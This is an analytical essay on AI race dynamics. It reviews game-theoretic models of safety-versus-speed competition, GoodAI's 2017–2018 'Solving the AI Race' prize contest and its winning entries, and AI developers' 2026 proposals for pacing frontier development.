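When the goal is distant, the benefits from each round outweigh the prize. A player can then start safely and copy the other's last move, so a reckless rival gains an advantage for only one round. Han and colleagues find that this reciprocity keeps safe behaviour common even when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work. In a revised version, *To regulate or not* (2019), they add that regulation can do harm where the risk is low, because it holds back useful innovation.

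That conclusion applies better to failed products than to catastrophes. With a 30% risk and the same speed advantage, unsafe development is the better outcome for the group in the model, because only the competitors' gains and losses count. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the setback among the competitors, which didn't change the thresholds for a near goal, but this version still leaves out people outside the race. The model also has players learn from many races, but a catastrophe in a race to general AI might prevent any further races.

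Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People chose unsafe development about as often at 90% as at 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and there were signs that falling behind had the same effect. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned tests, and the effect of position was statistically borderline, so the results need to be replicated.

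The workshop's main proposal was to build trust through cooperation with little at stake. Companies could train talent together or work with safety researchers, and new members could join alliances gradually. In the model, this approach works while the goal is distant and each side expects many more dealings with the other. Near the end, the prize can outweigh anything a partner might do in return. A company's good conduct in a joint training programme is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it thinks it is months from winning. Early cooperation would be more useful if it produced something that still works without goodwill, such as agreed safety tests or a right to inspect each other's systems.

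### The safety helpline

Afanasjeva and colleagues also suggested an "AI safety helpline", where anyone could get free, anonymous help with safety without saying what they were working on. This might reach developers whom no alliance knows about. Rosa (2017) left that problem open in *AI race avoidance*, where he asked how to guarantee a safe future with "unknown non-cooperators".

The 2013 model gives some support to the idea. In the earlier example, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If free help halved that loss for both teams, the leader's safety would double from 0.5 to 1 and the risk would disappear. Anonymity might help too, by hiding each team's progress. The group also called for transparency, which can increase the danger in that model, and acknowledged that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety.

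But an adviser who knows nothing about a system can give only general advice, and the hardest safety problems probably depend on details that a developer wants to keep secret. Nobody could check whether an anonymous caller followed the advice. The helpline would be useful to a careful developer who lacks expertise, but it would do little to stop one who understands the risk and accepts it.

### Is the first mover's lead decisive?

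Exponential growth alone doesn't put a leader out of reach. If two developers' systems both double in capability every six months, and one developer reaches each level six months after the other, the leader's system is always twice as capable. That ratio grows only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster, for instance because its AI does better AI research, or if the leader can hold the follower back.

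Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that either would be enough. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate rivals with today's systems, but not rivals one step behind. They add that followers can steal a leader's model or train their own on its answers, and that states facing defeat might sabotage its data centres. They concede that AI which improves AI could open up a large lead, but they argue that such rapid progress would also make the developer more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it couldn't use the AI to dominate anyone.

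In 2026 several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build the most capable AI. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes a consistent pattern in which open models, which anyone can download, close the gap to the best models within months. GoodAI's third scenario came closest to what has happened, because it expected a gradual transition. But developers got this far with general-purpose language models rather than a collection of narrow systems, and they competed fiercely. The small gaps between developers are evidence against the idea that an early lead in AI is decisive, though a later lead could still be decisive if AI takes over most AI research.

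A close race can be unsafe. In the 2013 model, a lead of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 1/6. If coming second is less bad, the effect is the same as lower enmity, and with an enmity of 0.1, the same lead allows full safety. If developers are close together and each believes the winner will take everything, they have the same reason to cut corners whether or not they are right.

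### When cooperation is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the usual argument that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the value of racing because it increases the risk of catastrophe and winning may not bring dominance. In their revised example, a country gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only partly right, because with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races.

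Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing provokes others to race. If the rival is certain to race when the first country does, racing has a payoff of 1, and holding back has an expected payoff of 3 times the chance that the rival holds back too. Restraint is then better if that chance is above one in three. But if the rival would hold back half the time even against a racing opponent, the chance has to be above two in three. These thresholds are only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended their numbers to show only an order of preference, but they show that the argument needs evidence about how rivals respond.

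Agreements can help avoid a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want them to include verification, so that each side can see whether the other complies, and penalties strong enough to deter cheating. Susan Craw, an AI professor interviewed in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), had already expected cooperation to be hard to police. A deal can also benefit both sides directly. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

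In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think the harm from losing control would far exceed the benefit of winning, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think the harm would be somewhat smaller, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so the workshop's trust-building could make a difference in this case. If they think it would be smaller still, both race. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level in development, and it shrinks as the winner's advantage shrinks.

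The result depends on how leaders see the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Trust alone would not stop a race between governments that think this way.

### A warning from a competitor

GoodAI itself wanted to build general AI as fast as possible. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva and colleagues describe the General AI Challenge as a way to "speed up the search" for safe and beneficial general AI. They also hoped that openness would prevent excessive regulation. A rival could reasonably have suspected that GoodAI wanted others to slow down while it carried on.

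The argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it, and a developer knows the pressure to hurry firsthand. GoodAI also offered prize money and invited outsiders to criticise its ideas, but neither step slowed the company's own work. A promise to delay a launch until outside experts had tested the system would have been more convincing, but Afanasjeva and colleagues made no such promise on the company's behalf.

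Companies have since used talk of a race for the opposite purpose. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that copyright rules would harm America's chances against China.

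The workshop's warning was open to this use because it included the claim that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who accepts that claim but doubts that others will cooperate has a reason to race. Afanasjeva and colleagues could have made their case without the claim, since developers who only fear losing customers or funding to a faster rival also have a reason to cut corners.

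## The "Solving the AI Race" prize contest, 2017 to 2018

*Avoiding the Precipice* was also the first step towards a public contest on AI races, the second round of GoodAI's General AI Challenge. Feyereisl's institute helped define the contest, and he co-wrote the text that contains the first plan for it.

Afanasjeva and colleagues planned two kinds of prize. An expert jury would reward the idea, preferably an actionable strategy, that did most to prevent the rushed release of unsafe AI. Industry leaders would then award a second prize, choosing from the experts' ten favourites and perhaps a few other entries. GoodAI dropped the second prize from the final rules, though it would have given some evidence of whether companies would accept an idea, which outsiders can only guess.

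### From avoiding a race to managing one

GoodAI and the institute discussed the design at a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. The 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Danit Gal, who later became a judge. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report. Feyereisl is not listed as an author or a participant.

The group questioned whether anyone should try to avoid a race. Competition can focus people's efforts, and too much compromise can produce a plan that nobody wanted. They suggested managing the race instead and making second place acceptable. The 2013 race model supports making defeat less harmful, but managing the race was also a convenient goal for GoodAI, which was competing in it.

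Rosa and colleagues assumed that companies in 2017 were racing only to improve narrow AI. They expected a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race towards self-improving general AI to begin in "possibly 15 years", or about 2032. Companies were openly competing to build general AI well before then, though whether the winner would take all remains disputed. The report's assumption that general AI would take a large, expensive project has held up better than the alternative it listed, that a small group might build it with a few key insights.

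After Tokyo, the organisers renamed the round from "AI Race Avoidance" to "Solving the AI Race" because they no longer proposed to avoid a race. They also postponed the launch, planned for November 2017, to give partners and the public more time to contribute to the design.

### Rules and results

The contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. Entrants had to submit a summary of at most two pages and could add a text of any length. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, they could propose a policy, a framework for analysis, a roadmap or a better way to approach the problem. The contest drew 59 submissions and 194 registrations from 41 countries. It received more than four times as many submissions as the first round, probably because writing an essay is much easier than building a learning agent.

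GoodAI's staff read every entry and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI names five judges: Gal, by then at Keio University, the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Virginia Dignum, the investor Rodolfo Rosini, and Rosa himself. Feyereisl was not on the jury. Each judge gave an entry 0 to 3 points on five criteria:

- **Impact:** how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity
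- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out
- **Acceptance:** how likely the people and organisations involved would be to agree to it
- **Integrity:** how ethical it is, including whether it puts anyone at a disadvantage
- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before

In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) announced three prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000. The top prizes went to Kesavan Athimoolam, to Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and to Ehrik Aldana. The runners-up were David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and the team of Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho.

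Athimoolam, a freelancer who was trying to build general AI modelled on the brain, wrote about reducing the problems of an AI race. Klimek, a business consultant, offered a framework for managing the risks as general AI emerges. Stuttard, a screenwriter, and Slabukho, a student of science-fiction writing, proposed a guild for AI engineers. The other three prize-winning entries dealt with cooperation between countries, the danger from other people's AI, and regulation by the industry itself.

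### When two countries would cooperate

In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Aldana (2018) considers two countries, with the United States and China in mind. Each can either join a "coordination regime", which jointly sets and enforces safety standards, or defect and develop AI on its own. Like the Prague group, Aldana assumes that the first mover will have a decisive advantage.

The payoffs depend on each country's beliefs about the likely benefits and harms. His formulas reduce to three numbers:

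- **r** is the net value a country expects from the regime, meaning its share of the benefits minus the expected harm.
- **v** is the net value it expects from a separate project of its own.
- **x** is the harm it expects from the other country's separate project.

If both countries cooperate, each gets r. A country that defects alone keeps its share of the regime and adds its own project, so it gets r + v, while its partner gets r − x. If both defect, each gets v − x.

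In one of Aldana's examples, a country working alone has a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 50% chance of a harm worth 9, so v = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The regime has a 90% chance of the benefit, which the countries split equally, and a 10% chance of the harm, so r = 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. The expected harm from the other country's project, x, is 4.5. A country therefore gets 3.6 if both cooperate, 4.1 if it defects alone, −0.9 if only the other defects, and −4 if both do. This is a game of Chicken, because each country does best by doing the opposite of what it expects the other to do.

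The table gives the first country's values in each of Aldana's four examples.

| Game | v | r | x | What the country prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | To defect in any case, although mutual cooperation beats mutual defection |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | To do the opposite of the other country |
| Deadlock | 7.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | To defect in any case, and mutual defection beats mutual cooperation |
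| "Stag Hunt" | −5.0 | 0.2 | 5.1 | To cooperate in any case |

With Aldana's numbers in the last example, both countries should cooperate even if they expect to be cheated. That isn't a Stag Hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do so too. His formulas produce a Stag Hunt only when r is below v and both are negative. Each country would then expect even the joint project to do more harm than good, and would do best to build nothing, which the model doesn't allow.

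The formulas also show that however good the regime is, a country gains by cheating a cooperative partner whenever v is above zero, because the cheat keeps its share. Aldana recommends verification and enforcement for the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also suggests persuading leaders that AI could be catastrophic, which would lower v. His formulas imply another remedy, expelling cheats from the regime. This would be enough in the Chicken example, where a cheat would lose a share worth 4.5 to gain 0.5, but not in the Deadlock example, where it would lose 4.9 to gain 7.

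Aldana acknowledges that a third country could complicate matters, that real countries make such choices repeatedly, and that these countries could hardly put numbers on their own beliefs. The theory therefore can't establish which game the United States and China are playing, and is more useful for finding out which beliefs would have to change. RAND, the American research organisation, has since built a model of a race to general AI around a similar trade-off between the advantage of moving first and the risks of hurrying.

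### The danger from other people's AI

A developer who makes its own system safe has not protected anyone from the next developer's system. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call methods for making one AI safe "local" and look for "global" solutions that cover every AI on Earth. They sort these into four groups:

1. **No AI.** Governments ban the technology or restrict something it needs, such as computer chips.
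2. **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from creating another.
3. **Many AIs.** A network of AIs keeps its members in balance and stops any that turn dangerous.
4. **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system, for instance through brain implants or computer copies of their minds.

They consider a ban unworkable without something like a world government. The second approach is easier to start, since one developer could try it alone, but they point out that it is dangerous. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, China could treat that as an act of war, and might attack first if it knew of the plan.

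The third approach needs many AIs of similar strength, which requires many teams to finish at about the same time. In the 2013 race model, such a close and crowded race is usually the most dangerous kind. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), Turchin, Denkenberger and Green note this conflict but don't resolve it. They estimate that there were already enough teams for several AIs to take off at once.

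In this later version, Turchin and colleagues add a test for choosing between local methods, based on whether a method can spread to the whole world safely and ethically. They think safety as a service, sold much like antivirus software, passes this test. A developer would buy the service out of self-interest, to make its AI follow its instructions. But they admit that a buyer could also use it to make an AI reliably pursue a selfish or dangerous goal.

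The classification is useful because, under it, anyone proposing a safety method has to explain what happens to everyone else's AI. It is less useful for choosing a policy, because the groups include measures as different as safety training and nuclear attacks on laboratories, with no estimates of how likely each is to work. Turchin and colleagues also list events that could delay AI, including heavy regulation, public ridicule and economic collapse, but not a leading developer deciding to wait.

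### A regulator run by the industry

In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley proposes that developers set up their own regulator. Many professions and industries already have one. For example, the American Medical Association sets standards for doctors, and the US Green Building Council certifies buildings. A similar body for general AI could certify safety work, inspect members, share discoveries among them and penalise those who race.

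Worley illustrates the problem with two companies that each spend $1 trillion to develop general AI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one wins, it makes $3 trillion and the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion. They could agree to tie and concentrate on safety, but each would be $2 trillion better off secretly racing, whether or not the other kept its word. Worley concludes that the penalty for racing must exceed $2 trillion.

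A fine that large is hard to collect. If both companies race and tie, each makes only $1 trillion and can't pay. The fine also has to be higher if the regulator doesn't catch every cheat. With a 50% chance of detection, it would have to exceed $4 trillion.

A more promising penalty on Worley's list is to shut down any general AI that a company built by breaking the agreement. The company would lose all $4 trillion of its revenue. On his figures, shutdown deters a company from cheating a cooperative rival if the chance of discovery is above 50%. But the inspectors would have to find the system before it could do serious damage, and a private association can't force a company to switch it off. Worley accepts that governments might have to enforce some penalties, and that the association might need an intergovernmental partner because armed forces could also join the race.

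Stuttard and Slabukho's engineers' guild is a related idea, but it organises the people who do the work. Engineers can refuse an unsafe project, though the guild has little power if employers can easily hire people outside it. Worley warns of the opposite danger for his own proposal, that it might become a "de facto 'guild'" and keep qualified researchers out.

The table applies the contest's criteria to Worley's proposal. The scores are only an illustration and not the jury's.

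| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2 | It could remove the incentive to race, but only among members |
| Feasibility | 1 | Industry regulators are common, but they don't impose trillion-dollar penalties |
| Acceptance | 2 | Companies often prefer their own rules to a government's |
| Integrity | 2 | It favours no country, but could shut out newcomers |
| Novelty | 1 | It applies a familiar institution to a new field |

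That makes 8 points out of 15, but the total can be misleading. Few companies would join a regulator that could shut down their most valuable product, though it would have a large impact. Many would join if it only issued certificates, but then it would change little. A judge who scores the strict version for impact and the mild one for acceptance will give a high total that neither version would earn.

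### What an essay prize can test

Judges can tell from an essay whether an idea is new and the argument holds together, but not how a company would behave once it had signed an agreement and thought it was about to win. The jury had to guess whether a proposal would be accepted, and Rosa was the only member who ran a company building general AI. The abandoned industry prize would have helped a little, although executives give up nothing by approving rules that don't yet apply to their own companies.

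The judges concluded that no entry gave a complete solution. Rosa therefore planned to make the next round more concrete and to test how robust the solutions were. GoodAI lists results for only two rounds, so that next round apparently never took place. GoodAI's later roadmap about the imaginary company C1 did not test the winning entries.

GoodAI could have run such a test cheaply by giving Worley's rules to teams playing rival companies and paying a prize to any team that won the race by cheating without being caught. The other teams could then have tried to close the loopholes. This would still have been a game, but it would have shown where the rules were easiest to break.

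The contest helped some of the ideas reach a wider audience. Five prize winners discussed theirs at a conference in Prague that August, and Yampolskiy invited entrants to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Turchin and Denkenberger published the expanded version of their entry there in 2019, with Brian Patrick Green as a third author. Yampolskiy and Duettmann reprinted the special issue as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2020. Worley wrote his paper for the same issue and posted it as a preprint in October 2018. A version from that November was still labeled "not peer-reviewed".

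Aldana's essay appeared in the *Yale Review of International Studies*. In it, he thanks his adviser, Allan Dafoe, for introducing him to the subject in a seminar on the global politics of AI, so the contest probably rewarded work he would have done anyway. GoodAI's staff also kept working on the problem. Afanasjeva and Yampolskiy co-wrote *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on coordination between great powers that came out of a 2018 meeting.

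### Developers' own proposals in 2026

In 2018 it was hard to say whether leading developers would accept limits on their own work, but in November 2026 two of them proposed limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

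A company can take such steps without an agreement or a regulator. Aldana describes unilateral restraint as a way to make a rival feel less threatened and more willing to cooperate. But a short delay has little direct effect. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same group had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Worley had warned that self-regulation could make it look as if more was being done than was the case, and a six-week pause carries that risk if people mistake it for a solution.

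OpenAI's proposal is closer to Worley's. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is some evidence that Worley's idea deserves its points for acceptance, although proposing limits is easier than keeping to them.

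Inspectors would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. Worley listed inspections among his methods but didn't specify what inspectors should measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

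Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could pass every inspection while still racing.
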